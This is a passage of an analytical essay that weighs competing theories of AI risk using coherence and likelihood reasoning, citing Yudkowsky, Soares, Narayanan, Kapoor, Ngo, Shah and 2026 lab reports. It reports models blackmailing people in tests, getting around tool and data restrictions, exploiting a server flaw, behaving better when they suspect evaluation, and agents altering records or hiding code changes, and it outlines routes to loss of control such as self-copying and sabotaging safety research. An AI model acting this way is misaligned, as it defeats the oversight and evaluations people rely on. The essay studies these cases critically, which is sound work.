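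ICM's P predicts each answer from all the others, not just from the earlier ones. This can change which combination scores highest. Suppose only 1 percent of people use mayonnaise on both, and the other four combinations have 24.75 percent each. Mayonnaise on either food still predicts mayonnaise on the other with certainty, while mustard on one goes with ketchup on the other only half the time. P is therefore highest for a combination that hardly anyone chooses, whereas Qiu and colleagues' measure now favors the common ones. Answers that fit together tightly can have a high P even if the whole set was very unlikely to begin with, as with the plot of a detective novel.

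Qiu and colleagues prove a link between their measure and accuracy. Suppose we know the correct answers to N questions, picked at random from a larger set. Then, with probability 1 − δ, the accuracy of any set of answers on all the questions differs from its accuracy on those N by at most

√[(−2 × coherence + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

If N is 1,000 and δ is 5 percent, answers with a coherence of −10 can do at most 11 percentage points worse overall than on the questions we checked. With a coherence of −100, the limit is 32 points. So coherence gives us a reason to extend our trust from the answers we have checked to those we haven't. But the limit grows as N shrinks, and it is too large to guarantee anything if we have checked only a handful of answers.

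They also prove that one lower limit on worst-case accuracy is highest when we measure coherence with the model that best approximates the source of the correct answers. They argue that a model trained on a huge amount of text is the best approximation available. They note that this doesn't show that the method beats others in practice, which they have not tested. It remains a conjecture that coherence is enough when we have no separate set of known answers, and they give only an informal argument for it.

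Their experiments were small. In one, a small language model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 math problems to fit its other answers. Over 40 rounds, its accuracy rose from 25 to 36 percent on average. Most of the gain came in the first 20 rounds, and the researchers suspect that it leveled off because a model can improve only so much from examples in its prompt. Before they adjusted the method, some runs collapsed, perhaps because the model settled on answers that were coherent but poor. In another experiment, GPT-5 wrote both honest solutions to hard math problems and solutions meant to be "incorrect but convincing". When a very small model scored the solutions separately, it assigned higher probabilities to the misleading ones. But the honest ones scored higher on the logarithm of Shogenji's ratio, which measures how much more probable several related solutions are together than separately.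 This is encouraging, because the small model could not have judged the mathematics itself. However, nobody had designed the misleading solutions to support one another, as a careful liar would.

Qiu and colleagues respond to the objection that their method could settle on a coherent conspiracy theory. They reply that the model's training text already makes most such theories improbable. If so, the credibility comes from the text and coherence only strengthens it, as weak foundationalists would expect. The reply is convincing where the text is mostly right. But in *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out that training a model to predict text favors whatever improves its predictions, and a false but simpler picture of the world may sometimes improve them more than a true one. If most writers share a mistake, the most coherent answers may include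 it. Hofweber and colleagues think that further training can make truth part of a model's aim by rewarding truthful answers, but then someone has to recognize which answers are truthful.

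## What can coherence tell us about claims on advanced AI?

Nobody can yet check what AI systems far more capable than people would do, and two works from 2025 give opposite answers. In the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that such systems would escape human control and kill everyone. In the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can keep control of AI and adapt to it as they adapted to electricity. Each theory is coherent, so the pair is a real example of the alternative systems objection.

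### Two theories

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that developers train modern AI systems rather than writing goals into them. A method called gradient descent adjusts billions of numbers, a little at a time, until the system scores well. They compare this with evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants and produced people who like ice cream. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, quote the book's conclusion that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Yudkowsky and Soares argue that once such an AI was powerful enough, people would die as a side effect of it pursuing what it wanted instead. They also argue that engineers can test their methods only on weaker systems, but those methods have to work on the first system strong enough to defeat humanity.

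The loss-of-control theory, which holds that superhuman AI would probably escape human control, is a weaker claim than this, since an AI could escape without killing anyone. It easily explains why models cheat on tests and look for ways around limits, but it explains less well why models have become easier to steer as they have become more capable.

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean like electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organizations to use those products. The last step is slow because businesses, habits and laws have to change. Electric power did little for factories' productivity for nearly 40 years after the first power stations, partly because owners had to redesign their buildings around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. A very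 capable system has only the power people give it, and they expect companies to keep limiting and monitoring that power. They accept that accidents and misuse will happen, and want society to get better at recovering from them.

Their theory easily explains why AI is much better at some jobs than others, and why developers find faults and fix them. It has more trouble explaining a technology that helps to improve itself and acts in ways nobody asked for, such as looking for ways around its safeguards, which electric motors never did.

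The theories conflict less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly forecasting the coming decades, while Yudkowsky and Soares describe what happens if someone builds superhuman AI, whenever that is. Both theories are compatible with slow adoption of AI. The main disagreement is about whether people could control AI that was better than they are at almost everything.

### Does a deep theory need to make predictions?

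Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued about this with Yudkowsky in 2021. Part of Yudkowsky's case rests on expected utility theory, in which an agent weights the value of each action's possible outcomes by their probability and chooses the action with the highest total. He expects any AI that can solve many new problems to work roughly like this. Ngo asked what the theory had successfully predicted.

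Yudkowsky replied that such a theory rarely makes new predictions, because people have already noticed what it implies. Evolutionary psychology implies that people enjoy sex, but anyone who hears this calls it common sense. He thought the theory still deserved credit, since without it we would have no reason to expect creatures to enjoy sex rather than rolling down hills. He added that natural selection and human beings are the only two major examples of general problem solving we have, and that we have to reason from those.

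Ngo agreed that fitting known facts is evidence for a theory. But he said people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits facts they already know, and that testable predictions are almost the only reliable protection against this. He also found it strange that a theory with so many implications for things nobody can check would make so few testable predictions.

The argument continued in the public discussion that Shah and Yudkowsky included with their conversation. Ngo said he wanted predictions so that he could tell a precise idea from a suggestive metaphor. Yudkowsky answered that Ngo was confusing two kinds of theory. Astronomers used Newton's law of gravitation to find Neptune, but nobody expects probability theory to predict a planet. For an abstract theory, Yudkowsky argued, we should ask how we know that the thing we are studying resembles it.

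Yudkowsky is right that mathematics doesn't need confirmed predictions like that of Neptune. But the claim that future AI systems will resemble the mathematics is about the world, so Ngo's request for such predictions applies to it. Utility theory can make predictions about living things, such as that a bacterium won't waste energy turning one nutrient into another and back. Confirming this would support the theory for bacteria, but would be little evidence about AI.

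Yudkowsky's own record shows why Ngo was worried. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that AI could become very powerful by improving its own design. Instead, the first big advances came from much larger neural networks and more computing power. Yudkowsky told Ngo that his argument hadn't been wrong about its own subject, but that something else had happened first. Ngo pointed out that the argument had therefore depended on the unstated premise that nothing else would make it less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed and said that one lesson was to state such premises. A consistent and well-argued theory can still mislead us about the future in this way.

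Yudkowsky does give rivals credit for predictions. In another conversation from the series, he and Ngo discussed GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Yudkowsky counted GPT-3 as some evidence for the views of Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, because Amodei had made something like an advance prediction about it.

### The Ponzi scheme

Yudkowsky's *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* (2024) attacks the opposite mistake. A salesman for a fictional investor, Bernie Bankman, says that everyone who invested has received 144 percent of their money after two years, and that it is unscientific to expect anything else. But a Ponzi scheme, which pays old investors with new investors' money, also pays at first. If an honest fund and a fraud were both certain to make the payments so far, the likelihood ratio is 1, however many payments there have been. To tell them apart, we have to use other knowledge,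 such as how rarely anyone really earns a steady 20 percent a year.

The salesman also complains that the fraud theory is unfalsifiable because it gives no date for the collapse. Yudkowsky answers that one toss can refute the claim that a coin always lands heads, but not the claim that it is fair. The first claim is easier to test, but that doesn't make it more likely to be true. If one coin in 10,000 has two heads, a toss that lands heads raises the chance that this coin is one of them only from 0.01 to 0.02 percent.

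He then applies this to AI. In his account, early models behave well because they can't make serious plans. Later ones say alarming things, and companies train them to stop. Still later ones are smart enough to hide what they want until they can win. Good behavior today would then be weak evidence of good behavior later.

That is valid, but a likelihood ratio of 1 doesn't favor Yudkowsky either. If hidden hostility and real friendliness predict the same behavior, the claim that the models are hostile needs support from something other than that behavior. The parable may also be unfair to his opponents. A later reviewer looked for people who argued in 2024 that AI wouldn't kill everyone because it hadn't yet, and found none.

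### Is the theory unfalsifiable?

Barnett and colleagues came closer to that argument in November 2025. They wrote that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone, although the theory "would most naturally predict" such plotting. They have a financial interest in the answer because they run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs with AI. They also don't defend the idea of slow change, which shows that an argument against one of the two theories needn't support the other.

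Their best argument is about how Yudkowsky and Soares treat evidence. In the book's online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of bad behavior, such as models that blackmail people in tests, cheat on coding tasks or flatter users. They say these cases fit their theory that AI systems have "alien drives". But when models behave well, Yudkowsky and Soares call language models "noisy sources of evidence", because companies train them to seem friendly.

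Good behavior has to count as evidence if bad behavior does, though it can be reasonable to give bad behavior more weight. Suppose models had a 60 percent chance of blackmailing people in tests if control is hard, and a 30 percent chance if it is easy. Seeing blackmail would double the odds that control is hard, and not seeing it would multiply those odds by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. This follows from the expected-evidence rule that Paleka and colleagues used to check forecasters. Anyone who treats blackmail as evidence that control is hard therefore has to think it less likely that control is hard if the blackmail goes away, unless there is another explanation for why it did.

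Barnett and colleagues also argue that the listed behavior is human, not alien. In a line-by-line reply, the commenter S.K. says that hardly any person would start calling himself "MechaHitler" because of a badly written instruction, as xAI's chatbot Grok did. S.K. adds that human drives wouldn't be safe anyway, since ordinary Germans supported the Nazis. That may be true, but if human and alien drives are equally dangerous, these cases are poor evidence that the drives are alien. Either way, the cases show that developers got behavior they didn't want.

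Barnett and colleagues compare suspicion of friendly AI to suspecting a coworker who brings cookies to the office of trying to poison everyone. Poisoners bring cookies too, so the cookies themselves settle nothing. We trust the coworker because long experience tells us that poisoners are very rare. We have no such experience with superhuman AI, so each side takes its starting probability from a comparison:

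- Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which gave people desires that don't match what it selected for.
- Barnett and colleagues compare it to a person's upbringing. Evolution can change a brain only through genes, which contain far less information than the brain does, while gradient descent adjusts every connection directly. People raised to think that lending at interest is wrong usually do think so.

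The second comparison is closer to how training works. But S.K. points out that people raised to condemn sex outside marriage often have it, so upbringing may control people's stated values more than their behavior.

On one theory, today's friendly models will stay friendly when they become powerful, and on another, they won't. We have assumed that both theories predict the same behavior until then. An observation favors one theory over another only if it is more probable under that theory, so no observation available today can favor either. Since neither can yet be tested against the other, calling one of them unfalsifiable doesn't help us choose between them.

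### The evidence from 2026

In practice, the loss-of-control and normal-technology theories make somewhat different predictions. Neither predicts that today's models will cause a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) rated the risk that the company's deployed models would contribute to one by acting on their own as "very low, but not fully negligible", and both sides could accept that. But some of what happened after the report was more probable under one theory than under the other.

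In July, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had reached real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such cases at Anthropic. In each, the testers had told the model that it was in a simulation, but a setup error had connected it to the internet. We would expect such an error with a normal technology. According to IT Brief, one model recognized that it had reached a real system and carried on, another persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Anthropic found no evidence that any of them had tried to escape.

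A list of four bad cases would be misleading about how often this happens if it left out Anthropic's search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no other cases as serious. The true rate is still unclear, because most of those transcripts probably gave the model no chance to do anything similar.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases. Claude got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, used link-shortening services to avoid limits on one of its tools, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and used a software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic says the impact was minimal, and it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

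This resembles something Yudkowsky told Ngo in 2021. He said expected utility theory predicts that if a regulation stops someone from making money, the person will look for a way around it. He deserves some credit, but he was talking about people, and anyone who has trained an AI system to finish tasks might have expected the same. The company's response also fits the idea that institutions learn from accidents.

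Other evidence concerns whether fixes last. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 percent of tests, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. Anthropic traced the behavior to online text that portrays AI as evil, which supports Barnett and colleagues' view that the models learned the behavior from people.

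But Willison quotes a warning about tests of this kind from Haiku 4.5's documentation. The model often wrote that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust the results to show what it would do in a real situation. Upstox reports that a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, also reasoned about whether it was being evaluated and generally became more compliant when it suspected it was. Anthropic doesn't think this kept the company from learning about important problems in that model. Volkswagen's diesel cars also polluted less during emissions tests, but engineers had programmed them to, whereas nobody programmed Claude to act differently when tested.

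Finally, AI is doing more AI research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of the share of research tasks its agents finish without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 25 percent of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

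The next table gives rough guesses at how probable each finding was under each theory. Readers can replace them with their own.

| Finding | If loss of control is right | If AI is a normal technology | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models get around restrictions on real websites, with little harm | 90% | 70% | 1.3 |
| The newest model stops when it decides that a target is real | 50% | 70% | 0.7 |
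| Blackmail disappears from the old tests | 60% | 80% | 0.75 |
| Models notice tests and behave better in them | 80% | 50% | 1.6 |
| Agents' success on short research tasks doubles in seven months | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |

Multiplying the ratios gives about 1.65. Someone who started out thinking the two theories equally likely, and ignored all others, would now give loss of control a probability of 62 percent. That is a small change for five findings, because none of them was very surprising on either theory. It is also fragile, since a reader who thinks the last two findings were equally likely on both theories would end up at 41 percent.

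The findings aren't independent either. If models notice they are being tested, we should expect blackmail to disappear from the tests whichever theory is right. Changing the ratio for that finding to 1 raises the 62 percent to 69 percent. Most of the evidence also comes from one company's reports on its own models, so a mistake in how it tests them could affect several rows at once.

### What nobody had seen by November 2025

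In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argued that the case for disaster depends on a chain of three events: AI rapidly improves itself, becomes superintelligent, and then turns out to have lethal goals. He listed what nobody had observed by November 30, 2025, but a list made a year later would be different.

| Not observed, according to El Louadi | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Sustained self-improvement | AI does a growing share of AI research, but people still direct it |
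| Strategic awareness | Models reason about whether they are being tested and act accordingly, but there is no evidence of deliberate escape |
| Lethal misalignment that nobody can fix | Still not observed. Old faults have gone from tests, and researchers have found new ones |

The first row has changed the most. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. In a November report, OpenAI asked what its agents' uneven performance implies about self-improvement. El Louadi had written that people controlled the process at every stage. People still set priorities and decide which ideas to pursue, but they do less of the work between those decisions.

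The second row was already doubtful when he wrote it, because Anthropic had published its warning about Haiku 4.5 the month before. On the third row, Anthropic said in a 2026 risk update that it didn't believe its Claude Mythos Preview had "dangerous coherent goals", though it had seen that the model was willing to act wrongly to complete tasks. Researchers on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describe new kinds of failure, including agents that alter records, hide a change to code or mislabel a transcript.

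El Louadi argued that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make us more skeptical. How much more depends on when the theory predicts one. If an explosion requires AI that can do research, nobody could have expected one in 1985. If the theory gave a 10 percent chance of an explosion by November 2025, the absence of an explosion multiplies the odds in the theory's favor by only 0.9.

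His argument from diminishing returns is weaker. Yearly gains on the MMLU exam fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while spending on research rose about fivefold. But a model that already scores 90 out of 100 can't gain another 16 points, so the gains had to shrink whether or not progress was slowing.

### Auditing both theories

The table below applies the tests from earlier sections to both theories.

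| | Loss of control | Normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| Facts it explains easily | Models get around restrictions and behave better when they notice a test | Developers find and fix faults, and AI is much better at some tasks than others |
| Facts that strain it | Models have become easier to steer, and one stopped an attack by itself | AI does a fast-growing share of the work of improving AI |
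| Predicted or fitted afterwards? | Its holders warned of the general danger before language models existed, but did not foresee friendly chatbots | Its holders took the pattern from older technologies, and have had forecasts for AI on record only since 2025 |
| Contradictions | None outright, but its holders count bad behavior and discount good behavior | None outright, but AI must be capable enough to be worth using everywhere and still simple enough to supervise |
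| Ad hoc additions to watch for | "The models are only pretending" | "This is still normal", however fast things change |
| Independence of its arguments | Low, because most assume that training can't reliably set an AI's goals | Low, because the older technologies it relies on couldn't make plans |

We shouldn't add up the rows to find a winner, because either side could gain points by splitting one of its facts into three, as the police could with Bill's departure.

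The row on ad hoc additions is more useful. When it first appeared, the claim that well-behaved models are only pretending looked like Vulcan, a planet that astronomers invented to save a theory. The claim now has a little independent support, because models do behave differently when they notice a test. But the evidence so far supports only that they notice tests, not that they are hiding a plan to take over. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly say that "normal" technologies have transformed the world before. But unless they say in advance how fast a change would be too fast to be normal, no amount of progress could count against their view.

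### Chains and alternative routes

In his conversation with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Rohin Shah summarized the argument for catastrophe in four steps, which in plain words are:

1. People will keep improving AI until a system can reshape or destroy the world.
2. To do that, the system has to predict consequences and plan around obstacles.
3. Training selects for ability without fixing the system's goals, and for most goals it is useful to survive and gain power.
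4. No method that anyone has proposed prevents this.

Suppose the first step is 90 percent likely to be true, and the next three are 80, 70 and 60 percent likely if the steps before them are true. Every step is more likely true than false, but the probability that all four are true is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 30 percent. To be 95 percent sure of the conclusion from these steps alone, we would have to be almost 99 percent sure of each one. A detailed story can make us forget this, as Linda's description did.

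The same arithmetic can mislead us in the other direction. Anyone can make a claim look improbable by splitting it into enough steps. People also tend to estimate each step separately, when they should assume that the earlier ones have happened. Even if one step fails, the conclusion may still come true in another way.

El Louadi's chain has this problem because it counts only one route to superintelligence. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that AI becomes superintelligent by improving itself explosively. If it doesn't, suppose there is still a 50 percent chance that people build superintelligent AI gradually. The total chance of superintelligence is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 65 percent. If such an AI has an even chance of escaping control, the probability of escape is about 33 percent, compared with 15 percent if we count only the explosion. Yudkowsky made a similar mistake in 2008, when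 he concentrated on self-improvement and overlooked plain scaling.

Several unlikely routes can together make an outcome likely. Suppose there are five ways for people to lose control of AI, such as an AI copying itself elsewhere or secretly sabotaging safety research. If each has a 20 percent chance and they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent.

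But the routes may share an assumption, much as witnesses may share a source. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that training can't reliably set an AI's goals. If it can't, each route has a 40 percent chance of working, and if it can, none works. Each route still has a 20 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to 46 percent. Shah asked Yudkowsky whether the argument was one of several fairly independent reasons to expect doom, or the main one, whose failure would change Yudkowsky's mind.

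Staying in control of advanced AI also requires a chain of successes, one every year. The chance of staying in control throughout depends greatly on whether the yearly risk of losing it rises or falls.

| Yearly chance of losing control | Chance of losing it within 50 years |
|---|---|
| Starts at 1% and halves every ten years | 18% |
| Stays at 1% | 39% |
| Starts at 1% and doubles every ten years | 96% |

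Narayanan and Kapoor expect something like the first row, since societies usually learn from accidents, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect something worse than the last row, since each new system is harder to correct than the one before. The two pairs could still agree on this year's risk. S.K. adds that we don't need to be sure which pair is right before we act carefully, because even a 20 percent chance of extinction would be far too high.

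### What needs observation

Some of the disagreement comes from vagueness, and better arguments can reduce it. Yudkowsky complains that optimists describe future AI so abstractly that they never notice contradictions. He says they imagine their helpful AI designing molecular factories when asked how powerful it will be, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it will be, and no single system fits both answers. Ngo similarly complained that he couldn't tell what Yudkowsky's theory ruled out. Counting contradictions would reward both sides for staying vague, so we should first ask each side to describe a particular system, including what it can do and who checks its work.

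Coherence can also rule out some combinations of beliefs. A person can't consistently treat bad behavior in tests as strong evidence and good behavior in the same tests as no evidence, or be 95 percent sure of a four-step argument while doubting one of its steps. Nor can they infer that AI is safe just because an explosion hasn't happened, if it wasn't expected yet.

Shah thought that much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky came down to whether AI could greatly help with safety research before it became dangerous. He expected AI systems' planning to improve gradually, and thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. No amount of consistency will tell us which is right, but observations could. Both sides could write down probabilities now for questions like these:

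- Will a fix that works on one model still work on a much more capable one, without anyone redoing it?
- Will models behave equally well when they have no way to tell a test from real use?
- Will researchers still be able to read a model's reasoning? S.K. cites *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which developers miss a dangerous fault because they can't.
- When agents do most of the research at an AI company, will progress speed up sharply, or will other bottlenecks hold it back?

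Barnett and colleagues expect such observations to be enough, because there is a long continuum between a powerless AI and one that could take over the world. They give the example of Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't conquer humanity. They think AI will spend time in that middle range, where people can see problems and correct them.

The evidence would still come from systems weaker than the ones in dispute. Kelvin wouldn't have found his mistake about the deep Earth by taking measurements in more mines, but Perry could ask what would follow if the interior flowed. Researchers can do the same for AI by stating what might change as systems become more capable, then looking for early signs of it in current systems. If a change appeared only after an AI could defeat every attempt to correct it, people would find out too late to act on it.
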